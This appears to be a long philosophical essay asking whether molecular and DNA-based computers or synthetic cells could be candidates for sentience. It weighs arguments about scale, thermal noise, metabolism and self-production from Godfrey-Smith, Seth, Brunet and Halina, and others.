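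The engineer Eric Drexler proposed nanomachines that would avoid thermal noise by using stiff, diamond-like gears, bearings and sliding rods in a vacuum. Nobody has built one. Heat typically moves a part by √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the stiffness of whatever holds the part, so a part held more stiffly moves less. At room temperature, a part held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would move about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of an atom's width. A floppy part of a protein, held a thousand times more loosely, would move about 0.6 nanometres.

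| System | Nanometre-scale parts | Energy per step near kT | Watery surroundings | Thermal noise drives the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chips | Yes | No, thousands of kT | No | No |
| Circuits that compute with noise | Yes | Yes, in the noisy parts | No | Yes |
| Drexler's dry nanomachines (unbuilt) | Yes | No, by design | No | No |
| DNA circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living cells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

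DNA circuits match living cells in every column, which supports step 2. But under some other reasonable definitions of the features, they don't match in every column.

### What "scale" has to mean

If scale means length, ordinary chips meet the scale requirement, because the parts of a modern transistor are only tens of nanometres across. Anyone who wants to exclude chips has to define scale another way, most obviously by energy.

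For a rough comparison, suppose that a small part of a chip stores a 1 by charging a capacitance of a tenth of a femtofarad to 0.7 volts. The stored energy is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules (about 6,000 kT). Heat makes the voltage fluctuate by about 6 millivolts. To turn the 1 into a 0, a fluctuation would have to move the voltage past the midpoint, 350 millivolts away. That is about 55 times the typical fluctuation, so it effectively never happens. Each letter of a DNA toehold, by contrast, contributes only about 2.3 kT of binding energy, so heat constantly opens and closes individual pairs of letters.

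Defining scale by energy excludes ordinary chips. But thermal noise matters only when the energies are close to kT, so this definition makes scale hard to separate from randomness, and Brunet and Halina's three features would be closer to two.

The argument also makes scale a matter of degree. Suppose engineers could lower a chip's voltage to 50 millivolts and keep it running. The midpoint between the voltages for 0 and 1 would then be only about four times the typical fluctuation away from either one. With billions of fluctuations a second, heat would constantly cause errors. The chip would have moved most of the way to meeting the energy condition, but its program would run badly, and it is hard to believe that the chip would be any closer to feeling something. A fine-grained functionalist can reply that low energies matter only in a system organised to use them. That is reasonable, but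 it means that the case for sentience depends in large part on the organisation.

Godfrey-Smith thought scale mattered partly because energy changes easily from one form to another at the molecular scale, as when the movement of an ion reshapes a protein. A DNA strand displacement circuit mostly turns binding energy into heat. If this easy conversion is the relevant feature of that scale, DNA circuits have much less of it than cells do.

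### What "context" has to mean

Godfrey-Smith emphasizes that metabolism takes place in water. A fine-grained functionalist should care about water for what it does, such as letting molecules meet and weakening the attraction between opposite charges, so another liquid that did the same things should be just as good. The magnetic circuits described above have no such liquid, so they fail this condition even though they compute with real thermal noise.

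DNA circuits pass this test, but the other chemicals in the water may also matter. Godfrey-Smith stresses that even the simplest known cells contain many hundreds of chemicals involved in metabolism, and that living things work through networks with many redundancies and small effects.

Designers of DNA circuits, by contrast, treat side reactions such as leaks and cross-talk as faults, just as chip designers treat stray currents. A well-made DNA circuit therefore has the wet surroundings of a cell, but its parts interact more like those of a chip.

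### What "stochasticity" has to mean

Randomness is the feature Brownian computers seem to have most clearly. *Revisiting thermodynamics in computation and information theory* (2021) explains that thermal motion drives their steps. In an ordinary computer, by contrast, engineers have to overcome noise.

Ordinary transistors also rely on heat. A transistor controls a current by raising or lowering an energy barrier, and electrons get over the barrier largely because of their thermal energy. The number that cross falls exponentially as the barrier rises, as it does for molecules crossing a barrier. This is why reducing the leakage through a conventional transistor tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts at room temperature.

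Chips still give predictable results because each 1 or 0 involves many electrons, about 440 in the example above, and the voltage is high enough that their fluctuations are harmless. DNA networks also average out their noise, because a typical signal strand is present in trillions of copies. These networks count as stochastic if the term only requires individual molecules to move at random, but by that standard chips do too, because their electrons move at random. The networks don't count if the computation itself must fluctuate. Bennett's computer and the single-molecule DNA balances are stochastic under either definition.

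Another question is what happens after random changes occur. Godfrey-Smith thinks it matters that a nerve cell's responses vary with its past activity, because learning can use this variation. In 2023 he agreed that noise itself is an important small-scale feature of living systems, but he again stressed effects that build up over time.

Bennett's Brownian computer needs noise to move, but the noise has no lasting effect on its state. When the machine steps backward, a later forward step only redoes what was undone, so after a thousand such detours it is in the same state as a machine that took none. If noise matters to sentience because organisms can learn from the variation, a Brownian computer has the right kind of motion but does not learn from it.

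### Living conditions and living activity

A machine could have all three features in the strictest sense and still be far from sentient. The features describe the conditions in which metabolism works, and a system can be in those conditions without having a metabolism.

Godfrey-Smith uses the three features to describe the physical basis of metabolism. When he explains why computers are unlike animals, he instead lists fine-grained properties such as many small computations in each cell, signal-like interactions between cells, self-maintenance and the control of boundaries. These are things that organisms do, and the three features help make them possible, but detergent enzymes have the features and do none of these things.

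Brunet and Halina look for machines with the scale, context and stochasticity of living activities. A machine could meet these conditions and still lack the activities.

Like DNA circuits, cells do logic. They switch genes on and off through combinations of "and", "or" and "not". Godfrey-Smith calls some of this control "proto-cognitive", meaning a forerunner of thought, because it helps keep the cell alive. He says that a collection of logical operations "with no metabolic point to them" would be a different sort of thing. DNA strands that calculate a square root fit that description fairly well.

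A metabolism would not be enough either. In 2016 Godfrey-Smith wrote that metabolic activity makes an organism a subject in a minimal sense, but that being such a subject is "not sufficient for subjective experience". He thinks an organism has experience only if it senses and acts in richer ways. Bacteria and plants have a metabolism and all three features, yet most people think they feel nothing.

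He does not entirely dismiss biopsychism, the view that every living thing has some form of experience. *Could all life be sentient* (2025) examines the claim that every organism is sentient, and leaves artificial sentience aside. If the claim is true, bacteria are sentient, but it gives us no reason to think that a DNA circuit is sentient too, because a DNA circuit is not an organism.

### What it takes to be a candidate

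Brunet and Halina could reply that they never claimed the three features were sufficient. They were answering someone who excludes machines because they lack the fine-grained features of life, so they need only show that some machines have those features. Calling these machines "candidates" then means that this objection does not rule them out, though others might.

Proponents could add that Godfrey-Smith left open the possibility of people realising living activity artificially on "a different path" from familiar AI and robotics. In 2023 he also allowed that an artificial candidate for sentience might not have to be alive, although its hardware would have to differ from that of present computers. Molecular computing clearly follows a different path and uses different hardware.

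This reply succeeds against the claim that no machine could have the three features. It is a weaker answer to the 2016 paper, because Godfrey-Smith said there that people might realise living activity artificially, and a synthetic cell would be a better example of that than a DNA computer. AXRLab's newsletter article *Artificial life artificial consciousness* describes a synthetic cell from the University of Minnesota that feeds, grows and takes 12 hours to reproduce. Feeding and growing are much closer to living activity than anything a DNA logic gate does, although, according to the article, Professor Elani of Imperial College London calls the cell a milestone on the road to life, but not life.

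A simple calculation shows how much removing a barrier could matter. Let q be the probability that sentience requires the three features, and let a be the probability that a machine with certain abilities is sentient if the requirement does not rule it out. A molecular machine with those abilities and the three features has a probability a of being sentient. A silicon machine with the same abilities but without the features has a probability of (1 − q)a. The molecular machine is therefore twice as likely to be sentient if q is one half, and ten times as likely if q is 90 per cent.

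But a depends on everything else about the machine. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1 in 100 for a very sophisticated AI system and 1 in a million for a test tube that sorts 6s from 7s. If q is 90 per cent, the sophisticated system still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sentient even if it runs on silicon, which is a thousand times the test tube's chance. The molecular system would be the better candidate only if it were almost certain that the three features were necessary.

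Brunet and Halina call molecular computation a "promising" candidate for sentience, which suggests more than that nothing rules it out. In 2023, Godfrey-Smith asked what an artificial system would need to be a candidate like a fly, an animal for which there is positive evidence. Flies appear to pay attention to objects, for instance, and their brain activity changes when they do, but nobody has comparable evidence for a molecular computer.

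Calling molecular computers "promising" is easier to defend if it means they are a good place to look for sentience. Seth thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Molecular computers are more like living things than chips are in at least a few respects, so by that standard they are slightly more plausible candidates.

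The case for molecular computers also depends on the kind of experience in question. Godfrey-Smith's 2016 argument concerned only experience relevantly similar to ours. Pober and Schwitzgebel object that recent criticisms of this type focus too narrowly on humanlike consciousness and do not address beings whose experience might be very different. If they are right, the barrier that Brunet and Halina want to remove was mainly a barrier to humanlike experience. A molecular computer would be a poor candidate for humanlike experience anyway, since it has nothing like our senses, body or brain. It is a better candidate for some simple, unfamiliar feeling, but the 2016 argument did not show that silicon machines lack such feeling.

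### Running a program on molecular hardware

Suppose chemists built a DNA computer large enough to run a conversation program that now runs on silicon, and the program gave the same answers, but much more slowly. Would running on molecules that jostle in water make the program any more likely to feel something?

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that, under computational functionalism, silicon can support a mind as well as flesh can, provided that the computation and organisation are right. A computational functionalist should therefore consider a DNA computer and a silicon computer equally good candidates for sentience if they run the same program.

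A fine-grained functionalist could give a different answer, but only if the molecular activity contributed to what the program did. In a good general-purpose computer, it would contribute very little. Designers build such a machine to run any program, and to run each one the same way whatever the individual molecules are doing. Chip designers do the same with transistors. Improving the design of a DNA computer therefore reduces the effect of its random molecular motion on the conversation.

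Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte (2022) make a similar objection in *Mind the matter*, a published response to Brunet and Halina. They quote Brunet and Halina's discussion of possible "universal Brownian circuitry capable of extracting useful computation from nano-scale fluctuations" and argue that this idea keeps the old division between hardware and software. In their view, the hardware would be molecular, but the mind would still be a set of coarse-grained functions running on it, with no real connection to the fine-grained activity underneath.

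Harrison and colleagues conclude that a molecular computer of this kind is not a promising candidate for sentience. The functions that AI researchers usually try to reproduce are complex, specific to human life and cut off from the evolution and development that produced them. They argue that building these functions from molecular circuits would be about as hard as building them from silicon circuits.

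The point about difficulty is the weaker part of their case. The difficulty of building something doesn't show what it would be like once built, and AI researchers have made a great deal of progress with silicon anyway. The objection to the division between hardware and software is more serious. For fine-grained activity to matter to the mind, it has to be part of how the mind works, not merely take place underneath a program. Godfrey-Smith makes the same demand when he says that in living systems the information processing is integrated with the metabolism.

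Harrison and colleagues do not rule out artificial minds. They draw on Chirimuuta's updated version of multiple realisability, in which the nervous system's living material is crucial to its functions, but other materials might in principle perform the same functions. On their reading, Godfrey-Smith rejects only the older version, in which the fine details are irrelevant. This makes his disagreement with Brunet and Halina smaller than it looks, because both sides can accept that something artificial might have the right fine-grained functions, though they would still disagree about whether a Brownian computer has them.

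A newer proposal leads to a similar test. Filae's *On the Molecular Turn* (2026), a blog post, reports that Milinkovic and Aru think consciousness needs computation that mixes discrete and continuous processes, is connected to metabolism, and has an algorithm that cannot be separated from the material that carries it out. DNA circuits arguably have the mixture, since strands are discrete and concentrations vary almost continuously. But designers can choose the reactions before the DNA sequences, so the algorithm can be separated from the material almost by definition.

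Some molecular computers do not run a program on top of their chemistry. In the DNA tile experiment by Evans, O'Brien and colleagues, the tiles classified pictures by growing into one shape or another, and the result depended directly on which seeds happened to form first. An argument based on systems like this would avoid much of the objection from Harrison and colleagues. However, the researchers used an ordinary computer to match pixels to tiles, and the tiles did nothing except assemble.

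Harrison and colleagues would rather start from active matter, whose units use energy to drive their own movement. They contrast it with a heated pan of liquid, where currents form a regular pattern but the energy comes from the hot surface and the molecules are passive. One of their examples of active matter is an oil droplet that propels itself. Chemical reactions set up flows inside the droplet, and these carry it towards the chemicals that keep the flows going. The droplet's movement, material and energy supply depend on one another, and they think a molecular computer lacks this kind of connection.

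Their paper is mainly about cognition and goal-directed robots, so it doesn't follow that such a droplet is any closer to feeling something. But the comparison shows a gap in what chemists have built so far. The artificial motors that shrink a gel keep turning as long as they have fuel but don't compute anything, while most DNA circuits compute an answer once, use up their fuel and stop.

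## Whether a sentient system must maintain itself

Some philosophers and scientists think a system can feel something only if its processing helps to keep that system in existence. A bacterium may starve if it responds wrongly to its surroundings, whereas a wrong answer has no consequences for the DNA circuit that produced it.

People who think a sentient system must maintain itself disagree about how much self-maintenance sentience requires. A robot that drives to its charger keeps its battery full, but it doesn't make batteries. A cell finds food and also turns that food into its own enzymes and membrane. Chemists could much more easily build a molecular system that finds its own fuel than one that makes all its own parts, so it matters which ability sentience is supposed to require.

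### How a bacterium finds food

Godfrey-Smith's main example is chemotaxis in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which moves towards some chemicals and away from others. The cell either swims roughly straight, by spinning a bundle of long filaments called flagella, or tumbles on the spot and sets off in a random new direction. It can't steer, so it gets closer to food by controlling when it tumbles.

1. Receptor proteins on the cell's surface bind molecules of food, such as the amino acid aspartate.
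2. This makes an enzyme attached to the receptors less active. The enzyme normally adds phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY.
3. CheY that carries a phosphate group drifts to the flagella's motors and makes them reverse. The bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles. More food therefore means less active CheY and fewer tumbles.
4. Over a few seconds, other enzymes attach methyl groups to the receptors, which returns the signal to its usual level even if food is still plentiful.

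The methyl groups act as a short memory of how much food there was a few seconds ago, so the signal depends on whether conditions have improved since then. The cell keeps swimming if they have improved and soon tumbles if they have got worse.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the cell swims along a single line at 25 micrometres a second, for 1.5 seconds when conditions are improving and 1 second when they are not. It travels 37.5 micrometres on each run towards the food and 25 on each run away. One run of each kind takes 2.5 seconds and brings it 12.5 micrometres closer, an average of 5 micrometres a second. Like a Brownian ratchet, the cell makes progress by biasing random movement.

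Chemotaxis is proto-cognitive in Godfrey-Smith's sense because it helps keep the cell alive. The cell seeks some states and avoids others. He thinks the cell therefore has a point of view in a richer sense than a digital camera does, because a camera senses and computes but doesn't maintain a metabolism or control its boundaries.

Two examples clarify his contrast with logic that has no metabolic purpose. *E. coli* makes large amounts of the enzymes that digest lactose only if lactose is present and glucose, a better food, is not. Chemists could build a DNA gate that follows the same rule, making a test tube glow only if strand A is present and strand B is not. Following the rule helps the cell get food when it needs it and avoid wasting energy on useless enzymes, but it does nothing for the test tube.

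The same gate could serve a metabolic purpose without any change to its logic. For example, if it were inside a droplet, its output could open a pore that lets in fuel the droplet needs to stay together. So nobody could tell whether a molecular computer had proto-cognition by examining its circuit alone, because that also depends on what the output does for the rest of the system.

Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether a metabolism needs proto-cognition or whether living things simply acquire proto-cognition quickly because it is useful. As far as he knew in 2016, every sequenced bacterial genome included at least one gene for responding to outside conditions, even that of *Carsonella*, which has only 182 genes and lives inside the cells of sap-sucking insects. Synthetic cells could help answer the question. A synthetic cell that grew in conditions so steady that it never had to respond to anything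 would have a metabolism without proto-cognition.

### Prediction and the living body

Seth bases his argument for biological naturalism on what perception and emotion do for an organism. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing what is causing its sensory signals. The brain predicts these signals, compares its prediction with the ones that arrive, and uses the error to improve the guess. It can also reduce the error by acting on the body or the world until the signals match the prediction.

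Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and the signals indicate 36. If the task is to find out the temperature, the brain should change its estimate to 36. If the task is to stay alive, it should keep the prediction as a target and make the body shiver until the signals match. Seth thinks emotions and moods feel good or bad because they depend on predictions that control the body in this way. Vision mainly serves to find out what is there, so visual experience is of objects in space. He suggests that the most basic experience may be a formless feeling of being alive.

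This regulation extends down to single cells. Seth cites a proposal that neurons sometimes fire spontaneously to prevent damaging chemicals from building up. If that is right, some of the brain's electrical activity maintains cells as well as carrying signals, and it would be hard to separate a neuron's self-maintenance from its information processing.

Seth connects the two levels through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how things that resist disorder stay in existence. An organism survives only in a narrow range of states, so it has to avoid observations that would be improbable for a creature of its kind. The surprise of an observation with probability p is −ln p. If a healthy body gives a certain temperature reading half the time, the surprise is 0.7, and for a reading with a probability of 1 in 1,000 it is 6.9. An organism can't measure this directly, but it can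 in principle keep track of a quantity called variational free energy:

free energy = surprise + the error in the organism's estimate of what caused the observation

The error term is never negative, so surprise can't exceed free energy. An organism that keeps its free energy low therefore keeps its surprise low, and tends to stay in states it can survive. Seth suggests that this process and the use of energy in metabolism are, in some physical sense, the same thing, though he acknowledges that researchers dispute both this and the principle's larger claims.

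This is the weakest part of Seth's case. Variational free energy is a function of probabilities, whereas the free energy that a cell gets from food is an amount of energy in joules. Statisticians routinely write programs that minimise variational free energy, so if minimising it were enough for sentience, a silicon computer could be sentient. Seth replies that in organisms the minimising is a continuous physical process, which the programs only poorly imitate. But then the physical process has to explain why life matters to sentience, because the mathematics it shares with a program can't explain it.

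Seth distinguishes two claims. The weaker is that we can understand human consciousness only in light of our nature as living things, and the stronger is that consciousness depends on life. His account of emotion supports the weaker claim well but the stronger one much less, because a thing's original use need not be essential to it. For example, feathers probably kept animals warm before any of them flew, but aircraft don't need insulation to fly.

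Seth also accepts that a robot with real energy needs could regulate itself in a genuine though non-biological way. If feeling depended only on prediction used for regulation, such a robot might feel. To exclude it, Seth appeals to self-production, which cells do and robots don't.

### Self-production

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" for the way a living system continually produces itself. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. In a cell, enzymes make the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

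A simple network shows why this is demanding. Suppose catalyst A makes B from raw materials, B makes C, and C makes A. Each catalyst slowly breaks down, but the others replace it, so the network can last much longer than any of its molecules. If C loses the ability to make A, A runs out, followed by B and C, however much raw material is left. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen used the term "closure to efficient causation" for the arrangement in which the loop is complete. Such a system may take in food and energy from outside, but it makes all of its own catalysts.

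#### A subject that makes its own boundary

Erik Bekkers and Anna Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system must produce itself to be conscious at all. They reason that a conscious subject must be distinct from the rest of the world, and that in a universe where everything tends towards disorder, only self-production can maintain the boundary. Their requirement allows any chemistry, but the system must make its own components from raw matter. A system that maintains itself with ready-made parts and a control loop designed by someone else therefore fails. Bekkers and Ciaunica say they know of no current synthetic system that meets the requirement.

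The argument depends on an unusual metaphysics that Bekkers and Ciaunica call biological idealism. In this view, experience is fundamental, and a living body is how a separate subject of experience appears from the outside. Someone who thinks that experience arises from physical processes has no obvious reason to accept that every subject needs a boundary of this kind. The claim about disorder is also too strong as physics. A quartz crystal can keep its surface far longer than any organism has lived, without doing any work to maintain it. Bekkers and Ciaunica could answer that the crystal is passive, but then activity, rather than a lasting boundary, would distinguish a subject.

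They also use "consciousness" for something broader than sentience, the fact of undergoing life as a subject, which continues in dreamless sleep. They say that a person who loses a toe under anaesthetic experiences the loss in this sense without feeling it. They claim that felt experience can't exist without this foundation, and that if a machine did have feelings without it, those feelings would be so unlike ours that they would need another name. But a machine that felt something would be sentient whatever we called its feelings, so this reply doesn't show that such a machine is impossible.

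#### Metabolism and causal organisation

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reach a similar requirement without idealism. They argue that what a device computes depends partly on how someone interprets it. For example, a circuit might output 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. It computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 0 volts means "true". Similarly, a DNA gate that releases its output only when both input strands are present computes "or" if the absence of a strand means "true". Bishop and Nasuto conclude that consciousness, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, can't consist in computation.

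The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai answers that even if the labels depend on an observer, the causes and effects inside the device do not. He proposes that consciousness depends on the right causal organisation. Bishop and Nasuto accept that a device's causes and effects are real, but reply that two systems could share a causal organisation while only one had a metabolism. That one would have something at stake, as a hungry animal does and a phone with a low battery does not, because it would cease to exist if it stopped maintaining itself.

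Metabolism is hard to separate from causal organisation, though, because a metabolism is a set of causes and effects in which some molecules make others. If one system has a metabolism, any system with the same causal organisation, down to each reaction, has one too. The two could differ in metabolism only if the description of their shared organisation left out the chemistry that maintains them. Bishop and Nasuto are therefore right that a coarse description can miss what they care about, but a fine-grained functionalist could agree and include self-production among the functions that matter.

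They support their view with *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism that contracts when something disturbs it. After repeated disturbances it contracts less often, because chemical reactions have altered its touch receptors. Bishop and Nasuto stress that no program is running and that the chemical changes are themselves the learning. This description is fair, but it also fits the DNA network that learned to recognise digits by changing its own molecules in response to examples. *Stentor* shows that learning doesn't require neurons, but not that learning by a living thing involves feeling.

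#### Whether closure is all or nothing

Bishop and Nasuto also rely on a mathematical result by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that a system either has closure or lacks it, with nothing in between. They infer that nobody can produce a living organisation by gradually adding mechanical parts.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The result may show that there is a sharp line between systems with closure and systems without it, but it doesn't show that chemists can't cross that line in small steps. If a synthetic cell needed 200 kinds of component and could make 199 of them, it would lack closure, and adding the means to make the last one could supply it.

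Nature also has few sharp lines between systems that maintain themselves and systems that don't. The bacterium *Carsonella* has no genes for making membranes or for controlling its own division, so it depends on its insect host for much of its maintenance. Godfrey-Smith thinks it may be better to regard it as part of the insect's cell than as an organism. He also thinks sentience comes in degrees. If so, it would be odd for sentience to depend on an all-or-nothing property.

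### Self-maintenance described as information

Another response is to accept that self-maintenance matters but describe it without chemistry. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025) use a theory by David Krakauer and colleagues that defines individuals in terms of information. Roughly, a system is an individual if it carries information about itself from the past into the future and has some independence from its surroundings. Such a system doesn't need a membrane, genes or a particular chemistry.

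Dror and colleagues think an individual also needs to update itself from moment to moment, fitting each new input into its own history. They suggest that a point of view consists in this updating. If consciousness depends on life only because living things are self-maintaining individuals, an artificial system that was an individual in the informational sense might be conscious too.

It is hard to find a measure of self-maintenance that includes organisms and excludes everything else. A stone's state today predicts its state tomorrow almost perfectly, but the stone isn't maintaining itself. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures to deal with such cases. One compares how well a system's past and its surroundings predict its future, and a system cut off from its surroundings scores low. Another measures how much a supply of energy helps to preserve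 the system's information. A crystal or a hard drive scores about zero on this because it keeps its information without a supply of energy.

Hinrichs and colleagues tested their measures on two simulated patterns. One was the regular currents that form in a heated fluid, which don't maintain themselves. The other was a set of chemical spots that feed, grow and divide. The measure of prediction barely separated the two, with scores of 0.948 for the currents and 0.988 for the spots. The measure of information preserved by energy gave the opposite of the expected result, at +0.69 for the currents and −0.69 for the spots. They conclude that the scores reflected how active each pattern was, and they don't claim to have measured a difference in closure. Other measures may do better, but nobody can yet use one of these numbers to settle whether a molecular system maintains itself.

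Even with a perfect measure, someone who thinks that feeling depends on a real risk of ceasing to exist would want to know whether anything threatens the system. Hinrichs and colleagues point out that a user can pause a simulation indefinitely, while some patterns of charged dust in an electrified gas fall apart as soon as the power stops. This contrast is less clear for organisms. Bacterial spores and frozen human embryos can survive for years with almost no activity and then be revived. They presumably feel nothing in that state, but since they can be paused, the inability to pause can't be what distinguishes living things from programs.

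The dusty gas also shows how simple self-maintenance can be. The dust grains form spirals that guide the flow of charged particles, and the flow holds the spirals together. In the laboratory, an outside power supply drives these structures, and Hinrichs and colleagues don't claim that they are alive. The researchers distinguish simple self-maintenance from the recursive kind, in which a system changes what it is doing when conditions change. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn but can't move to find more wax, whereas a bacterium can swim to a better place. If self-maintenance has anything to do with sentience, the recursive kind is much more likely to be what matters.

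### Whether living things support the requirement

Godfrey-Smith observes that everything agreed to have a mind is alive. This is weaker evidence that minds require life than it may seem, because we would expect the same if minds don't require life but evolution is the only process that has produced any so far. Two hundred years ago, everything that flew on wings under its own power was alive, because nobody had yet built a powered aircraft.

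Self-maintenance also doesn't seem to be enough for sentience, since bacteria and plants produce themselves and most writers deny that they feel anything. The biochemist Nick Lane partly disagrees. According to Seth, Lane proposes that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane, which its metabolism maintains, could be a physical basis for feeling because it reflects the state of the whole cell in relation to its surroundings. If Lane is right, an artificial cell with a similar voltage would deserve serious attention. Seth suggests that sentience may also require combining many kinds of signal to coordinate actions that matter for survival.

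Self-production might still be necessary for sentience even if it isn't sufficient. Researchers can help test this in animals by interrupting different parts of the brain's maintenance separately. People lose consciousness within about ten seconds if blood stops reaching the brain, so human experience needs a constant supply of energy or oxygen. Making new parts seems much less urgent. Drugs such as anisomycin can block more than 90 per cent of protein production in a mouse's brain for a few hours. The mice still move about, learn tasks and remember them for a short time, though they form poor long-term memories.

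If mice are sentient, it is hard to believe that they feel nothing while behaving this way on the drug. The brain can apparently run on its existing proteins for hours. A defender of autopoiesis can reply that most of the cell's other chemistry continues, and that sentience depends on belonging to a system that produces itself over days or weeks. But then feeling doesn't depend on self-production at the moment it occurs. An artificial system with a steady supply of energy but no ability to make its own parts might be much like the mouse in this respect, at least until its parts wore out.

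Medicine raises a similar difficulty. Bekkers and Ciaunica contrast a talking AI with a premature baby in an incubator, but both depend on electricity. Although the baby's cells still produce themselves, machines and nurses do much of what keeps the baby as a whole alive. Patients don't seem to feel less when a ventilator or dialysis machine takes over the work of their lungs or kidneys. If self-production is essential to sentience, it must be the kind that happens inside cells, and an argument based on an animal's struggle to survive doesn't explain why that kind would matter.

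### How close chemists have come

Once a single-use DNA circuit reaches equilibrium, it has nothing to maintain, and its strands last because DNA is a stable molecule. But a cell would soon fall apart if its chemistry reached equilibrium.

Fuel brings a system closer to self-maintenance, but fuelled systems differ greatly. When Leigh's motors run out of fuel, they stop turning but stay intact and can start again. Other chemists have made structures that exist only while they are using fuel. They can start, for example, with molecules that dissolve in water because they carry acid groups. A fuel of the same kind that drives Leigh's motors converts these groups into a form that dissolves poorly, so the molecules gather into droplets or fibres. Water reverses this change, but the structure persists as long as fuel reacts faster than water undoes its effect. Like a candle flame, the structure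 depends on fuel but can't go and find more, and it doesn't make the molecules it consists of.

Fuel also can't replace worn-out parts. If half of the working enzymes in a continuously running DNA circuit fail every ten hours, only about one in a thousand will still work after 100 hours, however much fuel remains.

| System | When its supplies stop | Makes its own parts | Acts to get what it needs |
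|---|---|---|---|
| DNA circuit that runs once | It has already stopped | No | No |
| Fuelled molecular motor | It stops but stays intact | No | No |
| Fuel-dependent droplet | It dissolves | No | Usually not |
| Synthetic cell made from purified parts | It stops working | Some of them | Hardly at all |
| Bacterium | It starves or becomes dormant | Yes | Yes |

Synthetic cells are the most serious attempt to build self-maintenance from parts that are not alive. Chemists usually start with a mixture of ribosomes, several dozen purified proteins and smaller molecules. This mixture can make proteins from DNA instructions, and chemists can enclose it in a vesicle, a tiny bag with a membrane like a cell's. They have reproduced several of a cell's abilities this way, though mostly one at a time.

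Part of the energy problem is that a cell needs far more ATP than it holds at once. *E. coli* contains about 3 million molecules of ATP at any moment but needs roughly 10 billion to build a new cell. A vesicle that started with the same stock and couldn't renew it would run out after about a three-thousandth of the work. In 2019 Bert Poolman's group at the University of Groningen reported vesicles that make ATP by breaking down the amino acid arginine. The vesicles kept the amount of ATP steady when demand changed, and also controlled their own volume to some extent. This is self-regulation, but the vesicles did not make the enzymes that carried it out.

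Growth and division can be easy if nothing has to control them. Jack Szostak's laboratory fed simple vesicles more of the fatty molecules that make up their membranes. The vesicles grew into long threads, which broke into smaller vesicles when the researchers gently shook the liquid. Making a complete set of working parts for each new cell is much harder.

Ribosomes are the largest obstacle to building a system that maintains itself, because they make all the proteins, including their own. A bacterial ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids. In a fast-growing cell, a ribosome joins up to about 20 a second, so it takes about 6 minutes to make enough protein for one copy of itself. In purified mixtures, ribosomes are often at least ten times slower. At one amino acid a second, a copy takes about two hours, and many mixtures stop working after a few hours. The system also has to make all its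 other enzymes and the RNA that accounts for most of a ribosome's mass.

Sebastian Maerkl's group in Lausanne worked on part of this problem in 2020. They put a protein-making mixture into tiny reactors and kept adding fresh materials while removing some of the old mixture. This would have washed out the essential proteins unless the system replaced them. The system remade several of its proteins from DNA and stayed active for more than a day. It still needed ready-made ribosomes and most of its other proteins from outside, so it was far from closure.

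Biologists have come much closer by starting with living cells. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute produced a bacterium with only 473 genes. Its cells grew into irregular shapes, but a later version with 19 more genes divided normally, about once every two hours. This organism does produce itself, but the researchers put its artificial genome into an existing cell, which supplied the first ribosomes and membrane. Seth likewise says that synthetic biologists in general have so far modified cells, not made them from scratch.

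The University of Minnesota's synthetic cell combines more of these abilities than the earlier vesicles. Whether it would pass Bekkers and Ciaunica's test depends on how much of its machinery it makes itself and how much it takes in with its food. If it takes in finished ribosomes, for example, it still relies on ready-made parts.

### Machine or living thing

Suppose chemists eventually built a cell from purified molecules that could make all its parts, repair itself and divide. Its first components would be ready-made, but this would soon stop mattering because each division would halve the amount of original material in a typical cell. After 20 divisions, a typical cell would contain about a millionth of what the chemists had put in. That would take ten days at the Minnesota cell's rate of 12 hours a division. Almost everything in the later cells would come from earlier cells, as it does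 in bacteria.

Whether these living cells would be machines depends on the definition. Bishop and Nasuto follow Rosen, who held that an organism is not a mechanism because a mechanism gets its organisation from outside. By that definition, chemists would have used a machine to start something that was no longer a machine. Hoffmann calls the working parts of ordinary cells machines, so he would have less reason to stop using the word for these cells. As with molecular motors, what we call the system would not affect whether it felt anything.

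Whether we call a system "alive" matters just as little. Seth says that life would matter to consciousness because of the properties that make us call something living, and a functionalist would also focus on those properties. If a laboratory made a cell that matched an evolved one molecule for molecule, neither Seth nor a functionalist would have any reason to think that only the evolved cell could feel.

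The system's history might matter to Bekkers and Ciaunica, who cite an earlier claim by Ciaunica and colleagues that a mind must grow through a history of keeping itself alive. The cells' descendants would acquire such a history, and would then meet every version of the self-maintenance requirement discussed here, as bacteria already do.

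## Whether molecular signals can be joined into one fast system

A synthetic cell that fed, repaired itself and divided would still not be sentient on Godfrey-Smith's view. In his 2023 talk, he concludes that "plants and bacteria are out." He thinks felt experience depends on how a nervous system joins its cells together.

### What the 2023 view requires

Neurons influence particular other cells through junctions called synapses. A nervous system also has large-scale dynamic properties, such as the brain waves that an EEG records from the scalp. These waves are partly distinct from spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send along their fibres. They come more from ion movements across cell membranes that are too weak to set off a spike. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that the combination of targeted signals and large-scale patterns is pivotal to felt experience.

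Godfrey-Smith supports this with an observation about experience. At any moment, a person's experience includes what they are attending to, other sights and sounds in the background, an awareness of their body, and a mood. He calls the whole an experiential profile. If the brain's activity forms one large pattern that every sense and bodily state disturbs, we would expect experience to be unified but many-sided in this way.

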